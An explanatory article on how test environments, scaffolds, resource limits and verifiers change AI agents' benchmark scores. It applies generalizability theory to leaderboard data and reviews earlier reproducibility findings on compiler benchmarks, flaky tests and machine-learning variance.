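# How the Test Environment Changes AI Agents' Capability Scores

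## What an agent evaluation consists of and where the environment enters

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web, and changing database records. Developers and outside researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solves. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, customers use them to decide which model to deploy, and safety teams compare some of them with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But a change in the machine or software an agent works with can make it fail a task it would otherwise solve. In one set of experiments at the AI company Anthropic, limits on memory and processing power changed the same model's benchmark score by 6 percentage points.

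Four benchmarks come up often in research on this problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each requiring a code change that must pass tests the model never sees. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or training a small model; version 2.0 has 89 of them, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service and must follow company policy while a second language model plays the customer. GAIA, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) introduced, has 466 questions that require reasoning, web browsing and tool use.

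SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up selection from the 2,294 problems that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected in *SWE-bench* (2023). OpenAI, which made the selection, stopped reporting scores on it because many of the tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The benchmark is still a good example of how an agent evaluation works.

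### One task from start to finish

One of its problems concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's pattern for checking new usernames accepted names that ended in a line break. The human-written fix replaces the end-of-text marker `$` with the stricter `\Z` in two places.

The *evaluation harness* is the software that starts tasks, runs the agent, grades the result and stores the logs. To begin an attempt at this task, the harness opens a container, an isolated workspace on a shared machine, from a container image, a stored copy of an operating system's files and installed packages. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the images have three layers: the programming language and its tools, then the packages the project depends on, then whatever the individual problem needs. The container holds the project's code as it was just before the human fix.

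An agent's *environment* is the machine it works in, including the operating system, processor, installed packages, memory and time limits, and network access. Somebody has to choose each of these. Harbor's *Task Structure*, part of the documentation for the harness that runs Terminal-Bench, has a sample configuration with one processor, 2,048 megabytes of memory, internet access, 120 seconds for the agent and a separate 120 seconds for grading.

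A model takes in text, produces text and stops, so it cannot act on a container by itself. The *scaffold* is the software that lets it act: the loop, the prompts, the tools, the memory handling and the stopping rule. For the Django task, the scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the bug report and a description of the available tools. The documentation of OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents, says that in each turn of the loop the scaffold shortens the conversation if it has grown too long, sends it to the model, parses the reply into tool calls, runs them and records the output. The model might search for the username pattern, open the file, edit the line, and run a short script to check whether Django now rejects a name with a line break at the end.

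Each command's output goes into the model's next prompt, so the damage from a missing package extends beyond the command that fails. The error also changes what the model does next.

Sources use "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, acknowledges in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that neither has a settled definition. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, while others call everything except the model a harness. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on memory and processor limits as a test of "the scaffold". Readers therefore have to check what an experiment varied rather than rely on the term used.

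The model usually runs separately, on a provider's servers, and that service is another component of the evaluation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models through different providers and found that some providers returned empty or truncated replies.

The attempt can also end before the model has finished, because the time limit expires or the container needs more memory than the limit allows. Anthropic explains that container software has one setting for the amount of memory it reserves for a container and another for the amount at which it kills the container. If an evaluator sets both to the same number, a momentary spike in memory use ends the attempt. A failure that the testing system causes is called an infrastructure error. Some failures fit this definition only partly, since an agent that launches a wasteful program is also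 responsible for running out of memory.

If the model does finish, the *verifier*, meaning the tests or grading code, decides whether it solved the task. Jimenez and colleagues grade each SWE-bench attempt in seven steps. The harness resets the project to its original state, activates the matching software environment, installs the project, adds the tests and applies the model's patch, meaning the lines it changed. If the patch does not apply, the harness tries to repair it. Then it runs the tests. Those that failed before the human fix and passed after it check that the bug is gone, and those that passed both times check that the patch has broken nothing else. A single failed or missing test makes the whole attempt a failure. Before admitting a task to the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues ran the same tests on the reference solution, the known correct answer, so they knew the environment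 and verifier had worked at least once, on their machines.

The harness then adds up the results, which involves a choice about how to count failures caused by the test infrastructure. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* provides a separate count of likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started, but those attempts stay in the total. A crash on the tester's side therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong patch does.

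All of this except the model and the tasks is the evaluation setup. The evaluator must choose several parts of it. For example, the sample command on Terminal-Bench's *Run* page specifies the version of the task set, the company whose servers host the containers, the scaffold, the model and the number of attempts per task.

A question-and-answer test has far fewer parts than an agent evaluation. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, needs a prompt template, the questions with their four options, settings for how the model samples words, and a rule for finding the chosen letter in the reply. The model answers once and runs no commands, so the test can't be disrupted by a missing package or a container running out of memory. There is also no long exchange between model and machine in which a small early difference can grow. Setup still matters a little. When Epoch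 AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. The provider's service can also fail, as it can in an agent evaluation.

### Working and grading

The environment affects the score at two points in the Django example. While the agent works, it determines which commands succeed, how long they take and what the agent can install. During grading, it determines whether the tests run properly on the finished patch. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail a correct patch because of the Python version or whether the machine ran Linux or Windows, which the model could not have influenced.

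How far apart the two points are depends on the benchmark. SWE-bench transfers only the patch to a fresh copy of the project. If an agent upgrades a package in its workspace and writes a fix that needs the upgrade, the fix works for the agent but fails for the verifier. Terminal-Bench tasks have traditionally been graded in the agent's own container. After the agent finishes, the harness copies in the tests, and a test script installs the packages they need, runs them and writes the result to a file. A package server outage during installation can make a correct solution fail. Since May 2026, Harbor has also let task authors grade in a second container with its own memory and preinstalled packages. Harbor (2026) gives "flaky package installation" as one of the reasons. The drawback is that the verifier receives only the files the task hands over. It cannot inspect a program that the agent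 left running, which would be a problem for a task that asks for a working web server.

τ-bench and GAIA depend on their environments in other ways. In τ-bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote the database operations as Python functions that always give the same result for the same input, and the verifier compares the final database with the only correct one and looks for required facts in the agent's replies. The operating system has little to act on. The simulated customer is another matter, since it words its requests differently each time, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of model for that role can shift scores considerably. GAIA's questions have short, unambiguous answers, so grading is simple, but the agent works on the open web, which no evaluator controls.

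In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave models a bug report and some retrieved files, and the models wrote a patch without running anything. The environment could affect those scores only through grading. Agents now work on the same problems inside a container, so the environment can affect both how they work and how their patches are graded. A researcher who re-runs the tests for old patches on a new machine learns only how that machine affects grading, not how the agents would have behaved on it.

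### Noise, bias, confounders and interactions

Errors in a score can take several forms, which need different remedies. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks on average and model B solves 55, with the same scaffold on the same machine.

*Random noise* is variation between repeated runs under the same conditions. Models' outputs are partly random, so in one run A might solve 56 tasks and B 58 even if A usually solves more. Averaging over more runs corrects the ranking.

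A *constant bias* is an error that shifts every model's score by the same amount in every run. Suppose a second machine has a fault that always crashes ten tasks which both models would otherwise solve. A's score drops from 60 to 50 and B's from 55 to 45. More runs will not help, because the fault affects all of them. A still leads by five, so the comparison between the models is correct, but someone checking whether A can solve 55 tasks would wrongly conclude that it can't.

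A *confounder* is a factor that affects the score and also differs between the things compared, so its effect looks like a difference between them. If A runs on the faulty machine and B on the sound one, B appears to win by 55 to 50. The same fault did not change the ranking when both models ran on the faulty machine.

With an *interaction*, the effect of the setup depends on the model. If both models run again on the sound machine, but with a different scaffold whose tools happen to suit B, A falls to 52 and B rises to 63. Their order reverses even though nothing has crashed and both comparisons are fair.

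| Setup | Model A | Model B | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the sound machine | 60 | 55 | A by 5 |
| Both on the faulty machine | 50 | 45 | A by 5 |
| A on the faulty machine, B on the sound one | 50 | 55 | B by 5 |
| Both on the sound machine, new scaffold | 52 | 63 | B by 11 |

The model–scaffold interaction is the part of the score that arises because a scaffold suits one model better than another. Its size is the change in the gap between the models. Here A's lead goes from 5 points to −11, so the interaction is 16 points. The constant bias leaves the gap unchanged, so its interaction is zero. Matching the setups removes a confounder but not an interaction, because the gap still depends on which setup the evaluator chooses.

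Memory limits can also hurt some models more than others. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Anthropic saw some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed little memory. Anthropic observed this on a single task and does not report that it reversed an overall ranking of models.

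The same disturbance can be noise or a confounder, depending on how the evaluator schedules the tests. Anthropic has noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because the model service slows down under heavy traffic. This drift is noise if A and B run at randomly mixed hours, but it confounds the comparison if A always runs at night and B at noon.

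### The model, or the model with its scaffold

The scaffold is a confounder if the score is meant to describe the model alone, but not if it is meant to describe the model and scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* takes the view that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together. This suits someone choosing between two finished coding products, since a better scaffold is a real advantage in a product. But if the question is which company trained the better model, a difference in scaffolds makes the comparison unfair. A difference in memory limits normally distorts both the product comparison and the model comparison.

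Epoch AI considers one standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but thinks evaluators need leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to find out what the best available systems can do. Tailoring the scaffold to each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test and makes the models hard to compare.

Published tables do not always permit either reading. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is better than most because it lists scaffold and model in separate columns. Its GAIA results include Claude Opus 4 twice, at 64.8% with one scaffold and 57.6% with another. The scaffold may not explain the whole 7-point difference, because the higher entry has the label "High" after the model's name and the lower one does not, so the model's settings may have differed as well.

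A score for "the model alone" is something of an idealisation, because no model can attempt these tasks without a scaffold. In practice, it means a score under a scaffold that every model shares. In the invented example, A scores higher with the first scaffold and B with the second. Averaging the two puts B ahead by 3 points, but including a third scaffold could put A ahead.

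## Statistical theory: when a score supports a claim about the model

If adding a third scaffold can change which model leads, an evaluator needs to know how many scaffolds a fair comparison takes, and whether adding tasks could work instead of adding scaffolds. Educational testers have long faced a similar problem, because a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the marker. The usual tool for such cases is generalizability theory. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces its first full treatment to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues.

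### Splitting up the variance

Classical test theory treats a mark as a true score plus a single random error, while generalizability theory divides that error by source. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, illustrates this with an imaginary examiner who wants to measure writing ability. She gives several people the same essay questions, has the same raters mark every answer, and calculates how much of the variance in the marks (their average squared distance from the mean) comes from each source. In Brennan's invented results, differences between people account for 0.25, question difficulty for 0.06 and rater strictness for 0.02. Another 0.15 arises because some people find particular questions easier or harder than others do, and 0.04 because raters disagree about particular people. The remaining 0.12 combines the three-way interaction between people,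 questions and raters with everything the examiner did not record.

If she tests people with three questions and two raters, averaging shrinks the interaction variances. The person–question variance falls to 0.15/3 = 0.05, the person–rater variance to 0.04/2 = 0.02, and the residual to 0.12/6 = 0.02, for a total error variance of 0.09. Reliability is the share of the variance that is signal, which is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

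A second examiner cares only about the same three questions and would set them every time. Being good at those questions is part of the ability he wants to measure, so the 0.05 counts as signal instead of error, and reliability rises to 0.88. The marks are the same, but his claim is narrower. As Brennan points out, he can no longer infer anything about how people would do on different questions. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, add that no single definition of a repeat test is correct for every purpose, so the tester has to choose one that fits the intended use of the scores.

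With AI agents, models take the place of people, tasks the place of questions, and scaffolds the place of raters.

### A formula for ranking models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agent benchmarks. Their formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models is:

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_res/(n_i · n_a))

- σ²_M is the variance between models in average ability, over all the tasks and scaffolds the claim covers.
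- σ²_IM is the task–model interaction: some models are better at some tasks. (The I is for "item".)
- σ²_MA is the model–scaffold interaction: some models do better with some scaffolds. (The A is for "agent".)
- σ²_res is the residual, which includes the luck of a single run.
- n_i is the number of tasks and n_a the number of scaffolds. Every model attempts every task with every scaffold.

The variances are in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Analysts use this scale because each attempt either passes or fails. On this scale, the statistical model sets the residual variance by convention at π²/3, about 3.29, rather than estimating it from the data.

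The formula leaves out a scaffold's overall quality and a task's overall difficulty. Like any constant bias, these shift every model's log-odds equally, so they cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The formula includes the interactions because they change the gap between models.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports both patterns in a small test on τ-bench. One scaffold gave all three models their lowest scores. Another widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from one task to three, with only 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold.

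The subtraction is valid only if both models used the same scaffolds on the same tasks. Otherwise, scaffold quality is a confounder and the formula does not apply.

### A worked example

With invented variances of σ²_M = 1, σ²_IM = 1 and σ²_MA = 0.5, and a residual variance of 3.29, a test with 100 tasks and one scaffold has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033) ≈ 0.65. Nearly all the error comes from the model–scaffold interaction, which adding tasks does not reduce.

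| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one scaffold | 100 | 0.65 |
| 300 tasks, one scaffold | 300 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited tasks, one scaffold | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 100 tasks, three scaffolds | 300 | 0.84 |

With 300 attempts, an evaluator can raise the benchmark's reliability from 0.65 to 0.66 by adding tasks, or to 0.84 by adding scaffolds. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.65 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 80% of the time. At 0.84, this rises to about 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

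If the evaluator wants to rank finished products instead, scaffold quality and the match between scaffold and model both count as signal, and only the choice of tasks and the residual count as error. The calculation now also includes σ²_A, the variance from general differences between scaffolds, and σ²_IA, the variance from scaffolds suiting particular tasks. If σ²_A is 0.5 and σ²_IA is 1, the signal is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 and the error is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/100. What Hardy and colleagues call system reliability is then 0.97, so the 100 tasks rank products very reliably, although their ranking of models is rather unreliable.

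### What the leaderboard data show

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances for nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using 29,923 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds. They also analysed part of the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks contribute too few tasks for separate estimates. The figures below are all from the leaderboard.

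| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | System reliability | Model reliability | Model reliability with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
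| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

System reliability is at least 0.935 on every benchmark, while model reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. The largest gain in model reliability from adding unlimited tasks would be about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out errands on live websites, would gain almost nothing because it already has 300 tasks.

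System reliability is expected to be higher than model reliability because its definition counts more of the variance as signal. The size of the gap is more informative. With a model reliability of 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web, scores would put two randomly chosen models in the right order only about 63% of the time.

The reliability figures for models seem to describe a test with one scaffold, even though the data contain two or three. On GAIA, Hardy and colleagues attribute 4.2% of the variance to models and 7.9% to the model–scaffold interaction. With unlimited tasks, the formula gives a reliability of 0.35 for one scaffold and 0.52 for two, and the published figure is 0.325. An evaluator who averages over several scaffolds should therefore get a more reliable score than the table suggests, but the size of the gain depends on the benchmark. If the estimate for Online-Mind2Web is accurate,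 a reliability of 0.75 would require about 17 scaffolds, even with unlimited tasks.

A related measure, inter-scaffold reliability, expresses how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree about the models if both used the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA + σ²_res/n_i)

The task–model interaction is in the numerator here because a model that happens to be good at the chosen tasks will score well with both scaffolds. Estimates run from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. Scaffold choice therefore affects model rankings a great deal on some benchmarks and fairly little on others.

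Hardy and colleagues also fitted all nine benchmarks together. This joint analysis gives an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they help to solve. Two scaffolds can thus have similar totals and still succeed on different tasks. For evaluators who want to rank models on agentic work in general, the analysis also supports spreading tasks over more benchmarks. Using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The Harbor Index data show a similar pattern.

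### How far to trust these estimates

The main weakness is that few models ran with more than one scaffold. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 model–scaffold combinations, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of 24 models did. An interaction is a change in the gap between two models when the scaffold changes, so measuring one requires at least two models that ran with both scaffolds. USACO's estimate of 0.375 must therefore come largely from the prior, which is the analysts' assumptions about plausible variances before they looked at the data. GAIA provides a much better basis for estimating interactions because 13 of its 21 models ran with both scaffolds.

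There is also little overlap across benchmarks, since 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark and only nine models appear on all of them. Hardy and colleagues show that the overlap is enough to separate the variances in principle, but they acknowledge that the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004, where changing the scaffold would scramble the ranking, to 0.577, where the ranking would be nearly as stable as in the worked example. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard is 0.631 to 0.947, so the two benchmarks probably do differ in reliability.

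*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has the same difficulty, despite a more complete design. It analyzes every combination of five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. Its reliability estimate was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, which rules out very little because five models are too few to estimate how much models differ.

The analysis also assumes that scaffolds are random draws from a larger population. Brennan concedes that random sampling is seldom literally true in educational testing either, but considers it a useful idealisation. The assumption is less plausible here, because the leaderboard typically pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. Models' relative scores may differ more between two such scaffolds than between two ordinary coding scaffolds, in which case the model reliabilities are too low for someone choosing among ordinary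 scaffolds. An evaluator who will use only one scaffold can treat it as fixed, like the second examiner's questions. In the worked example, this moves the 0.5 from error to signal and raises reliability from 0.65 to 0.97, but the result then does not apply to other scaffolds.

Reliability also depends on which models are in the pool. If the models in the worked example were more alike, with σ²_M at 0.25 instead of 1, reliability would fall from 0.65 to 0.32 with no change to the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues stress this because current leading models score close together. Low reliability may mean that the benchmark is poor, or that the models are so alike that hardly any benchmark could separate them reliably. Hardy and colleagues also count a model run at two reasoning-effort settings as two models, so their pool of 54 looks more varied in origin than it is.

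Some benchmarks look more reliable on the log-odds scale than on the percentage scale. On SciCode, a set of research coding problems, all the models solve fewer than 10% of the tasks, and at that level a sizeable difference in log-odds is a tiny difference in percentage points. Hardy and colleagues also published variance shares on the percentage scale, and putting those into the formula gives SciCode a model reliability of about 0.4, compared with 0.811 on the log-odds scale.

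When Hardy and colleagues removed each model in turn, the share of variance due to models stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the joint reliability more than removing any other benchmark. The estimates predicted how models rank on four outside benchmarks better than plain averages did, although three of those comparisons included only six or seven models. The evidence is good that rankings of models are less reliable than rankings of systems, and that adding tasks often won't help. The individual figures are rough, and those for USACO are close to uninformative.

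### Reliable rankings, unreliable scores

Everything so far is about order. Many decisions depend instead on the score itself, for example whether a model solves enough tasks to cross a safety threshold. A constant bias leaves the ranking intact but can still move a model across the threshold. For such decisions, the variances that cancelled out of the ranking formula have to come back in:

absolute reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + (σ²_I + σ²_IM)/n_i + (σ²_A + σ²_MA)/n_a + (σ²_IA + σ²_res)/(n_i · n_a))

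The new symbol, σ²_I, is the variance in difficulty between tasks. Because the extra terms all count as error, absolute reliability can never exceed ranking reliability. In Brennan's essay example, absolute reliability is 0.68, compared with 0.74 for ranking. In the worked example, with a σ²_I of 4, it is 0.48, compared with 0.65. The drop in the worked example comes mainly from general differences between scaffolds, which a test with one scaffold cannot average away. Task difficulty contributes little because its variance is averaged over 100 tasks.

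Hardy and colleagues found that absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and near zero on several. They conclude that the leaderboard's data cannot support reliable absolute scores for models. Absolute reliability must be the lower of the two, but the near-zero values are probably too low. For this analysis they switched to the percentage scale but kept the same prior, which on a scale from 0 to 1 allows for differences between scaffolds far larger than could exist. Data from only two scaffolds cannot correct for that prior. On GAIA, the Bayesian estimate attributes 47% of the variance to scaffolds, while the paper's conventional estimate from the same data attributes 4%. For a test with one scaffold, the Bayesian variances give an absolute reliability of about 0.04 and the conventional ones about 0.22, both too low for a threshold decision.

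Whether a claim is about a model or a system also matters for absolute scores. If a threshold applies to one system, the scaffold is part of what the evaluator is measuring, and absolute reliability in the worked example is 0.96. A claim that a model stays below a threshold whatever scaffold it uses is much harder to support.

### Factors with only one setting

None of these formulas has a term for the operating system, the processor, the memory limit or the company serving the model. Hardy and colleagues recorded only the benchmark, task, model and scaffold of each attempt, so the analysis attributes variation from any other source to one of these or to the residual. If memory limits varied at random between attempts, their effect is in the residual. If each scaffold came with its own container image, the image's effect is counted as part of the scaffold's.

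The most misleading case is when every attempt used the same setting. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". His example is a writing test with a single essay question. Some people happen to be good at that question. Without a second question for comparison, the analysis can't distinguish their luck from writing ability, so it counts both as ability and overstates the test's reliability.

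The same would happen if every model ran on one type of machine. Suppose 0.2 of the worked example's σ²_M of 1 comes from some models suiting that machine better than others do, perhaps because they use less memory. The analyst would still calculate a reliability of 0.65, but the correct figure for a claim about models on machines in general is 0.8/1.54, or 0.52.

Repeating the test does not expose the problem. Brennan describes testing organisations that cite high agreement between raters across many studies as proof that their scoring is reliable. Each study uses only one question, and averaging the studies does not remove that flaw. Similarly, an evaluator who runs a benchmark a hundred times on the same cloud machines and gets nearly the same ranking each time has shown only that the ranking is stable on those machines.

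A constant bias is even harder to find this way. It adds no variance, so reliability can be high while every score is too low. Lee and Harris class such systematic errors as threats to validity (whether a test measures what it should) and note that they rarely play a part in reliability estimates.

Separating a hidden factor's effect from differences between the models requires varying that factor. Brennan recommends a side study in which the same people, or here the same models, are tested under at least two settings of the factor. The side study can be smaller than the main one. Testing a handful of models under both a tight and a generous memory limit would give a first estimate of how much the limit changes their ranking. Where no such study exists, he suggests reporting the range of possible reliabilities instead of a single figure.

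## What software and machine-learning reproducibility research had already found

Computer scientists have run side studies of the kind Brennan recommends, in which a researcher deliberately varies something that everyone else holds constant. The best known is by Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* They examined the routine question of whether a compiler, which translates source code into a program the processor can run, produces faster programs at optimisation level O3 than at level O2.

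### Program speed and an unused variable

Mytkowicz and colleagues timed 12 programs from a standard benchmark suite, mostly on two Intel processors, a Pentium 4 and a Core 2. They varied two things that should not affect the timings. The first was the total size of the Unix environment variables, which are text settings that the operating system passes to every program. They changed it by lengthening a dummy variable that none of the programs used. The second was link order, the order in which a tool joins the separately compiled pieces of a program into one file.

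Environment size and link order both changed the results. For one program on the Core 2, O3 was 12% slower than O2 with one environment size and 9% faster with another. For a second program, changing the link order turned O3's 7% slowdown into an 8% speedup. These were the extremes. For the median program on the Core 2, the measured benefit of O3 moved by about 1 percentage point across environment sizes and 2 points across link orders, compared with 4 and 8 points on the Pentium 4. Even on the Core 2, changing the environment size changed whether O3 appeared to help or hurt performance for four of the 12 programs, and changing the link order did so for five.

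Each figure was an average of five runs that agreed closely, so a researcher who kept to one setup would have got the same misleading answer every time. The effect of the optimisation level depended on the setup, which is an interaction as defined earlier.

The length of an environment variable can affect how fast a program runs. Unix loads environment variables into memory ahead of the call stack, where a running program keeps its local variables, so a longer variable shifts the stack to a different address. The same data can take longer to handle at some addresses than at others, because processors move data in fixed-size blocks and use addresses to predict, for example, whether a read has to wait for an earlier write.

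Mytkowicz and colleagues checked this explanation by holding the stack's starting address fixed while they varied the size of the variables. The effect disappeared for every program except one, which copied the variables into the heap, another region of memory. Fixing the heap's address too removed most of the remaining effect. They call this procedure causal analysis. The researcher proposes a cause, changes it while changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the result responds as predicted.

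They also looked at 133 recent papers from four leading conferences. Of these, 88 included an experimental evaluation, and none dealt adequately with this kind of bias. The papers reported a median speedup of 10%, which is small enough that such a bias could hide a real speedup or produce a false one.

### Randomising the setup

To test whether errors of this sort cancel out over a whole benchmark, Mytkowicz and colleagues averaged the benefit of O3 over all 12 programs in each of 66 setups. The averages still varied by 7%, and the researchers concluded that the programs were not diverse enough for the errors to cancel.

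They proposed randomising the setup. This means varying the factors that might matter, measuring both alternatives in every resulting setup, and comparing the two distributions. For the program that had shown anything from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup, they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and ran each of the 484 setups three times. O3 made the program 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3 percentage points. They acknowledge that the method protects only against the factors that the researcher thought to vary.

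*STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) randomizes a program's memory layout automatically. It moves the program's functions and stack to new random addresses every half second during a run, and also places new heap data at random, so each run averages over many layouts. Curtsinger and Berger tested 18 programs with a different compiler. O3 differed significantly from O2 on nine of them, and made three of those nine slower. Across all 18, they could not distinguish the difference from chance (p = 0.26). A test of 18 programs could easily miss a small average gain, so this doesn't prove that O3 does nothing, but it is a modest result for a setting that programmers use because they expect it to make code faster.

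### Flaky tests

In the compiler experiments, the setup affected only how long the programs took. A setup can also change whether a test passes, which matters more for agents because most verifiers for coding tasks are ordinary software tests. Tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code are called flaky. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 73,000 of Google's 1.6 million test failures on an average day came from flaky tests.

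Luo and colleagues searched the change histories of the Apache Software Foundation's projects for messages containing "intermit" or "flak". They inspected 201 likely fixes from 51 projects and could identify the cause in 161 cases. The three most common causes account for more than three quarters of them:

| Cause | Cases | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous waiting | 74 | The test starts something, such as a server, and checks the result before it is ready |
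| Concurrency | 32 | Parallel threads interfere with each other |
| Test order | 19 | The test relies on files or data that another test creates or alters |

The rest include network failures, memory leaks, dependence on the clock and careless use of random numbers. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) later studied Microsoft's proprietary software and also found that asynchronous waiting was the most common cause.

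In 154 of the 161 cases (96%) in Luo and colleagues' data, the flakiness did not depend on the platform (the operating system, hardware or Java version). Only four tests needed a particular operating system to fail. Evaluators still have two reasons to be cautious about ignoring the machine. A test that always passes on Linux and always fails on Windows isn't flaky, so a search for intermittent failures would tend to miss it. And a test that can fail on any platform may still fail more often on a slow one. One test in the sample started a server, waited exactly two seconds and then checked that the server was running. In 20 of the 74 waiting cases, developers responded by adding or lengthening a fixed pause like this one. That makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a container with half the processing power could bring the failures back.

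Small failure rates add up when a verifier requires every test to pass, as SWE-bench's does. If each of 100 tests wrongly fails a correct solution once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, the verifier will reject that solution 9.5% of the time.

Software developers have independently proposed something like setup randomisation. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies of Flaky Tests* (2021), practitioners asked for tools that rerun tests under different system configurations, because repeating a flaky test on one machine may never trigger the failure.

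### Variation in machine-learning results

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problems a few years before language-model agents became common. The closest precedent is in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, often by controlling a simulated robot. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each. The difference between the averages was significant on a standard statistical test, even though the groups differed only in their seeds. Because there are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, one such result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how often it does.

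"Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" compared three published implementations of the same algorithm, TRPO, using the same settings on a simulated running robot. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors between 140 and 317. The implementations differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the method for fitting one of the networks. Researchers testing a new algorithm would have found the lowest-scoring implementation much easier to beat than the highest-scoring one.

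Henderson and colleagues also found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the task. Of four algorithms, DDPG came first on the running robot and last on a hopping one. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its movements, which can make the less stable hopping robot fall suddenly, and a fall ends the attempt early.

#### Where the variance comes from

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation in benchmark results. They used five tasks covering images, language and protein binding, and for each source they trained a model 200 times while holding the others fixed. The largest source was the choice of examples for the training and test data. The model's random starting weights, which researchers varied most often, generally caused less than half as much variance. The combined variation was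 about as large as the typical published improvement over the previous best result.

They also worked out why repeating runs helps less than people expect. If every run shares some arbitrary choice, the runs are correlated, and the variance of their average is:

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

Here V is the variance of a single run, k is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between runs that the shared choice causes. As k grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.2, the variance of the runs' average is 0.28V with ten runs and still 0.21V with a hundred. If the runs shared nothing, it would be 0.10V and 0.01V.

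In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, averaging runs that differed only in their starting weights was never better than averaging about two fully independent runs, however many runs were used. Averaging runs that varied everything except the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, tuned before training) was as good as averaging between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. This took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for re-tuning the hyperparameters every time. They therefore advise randomising as many sources of variation as possible.

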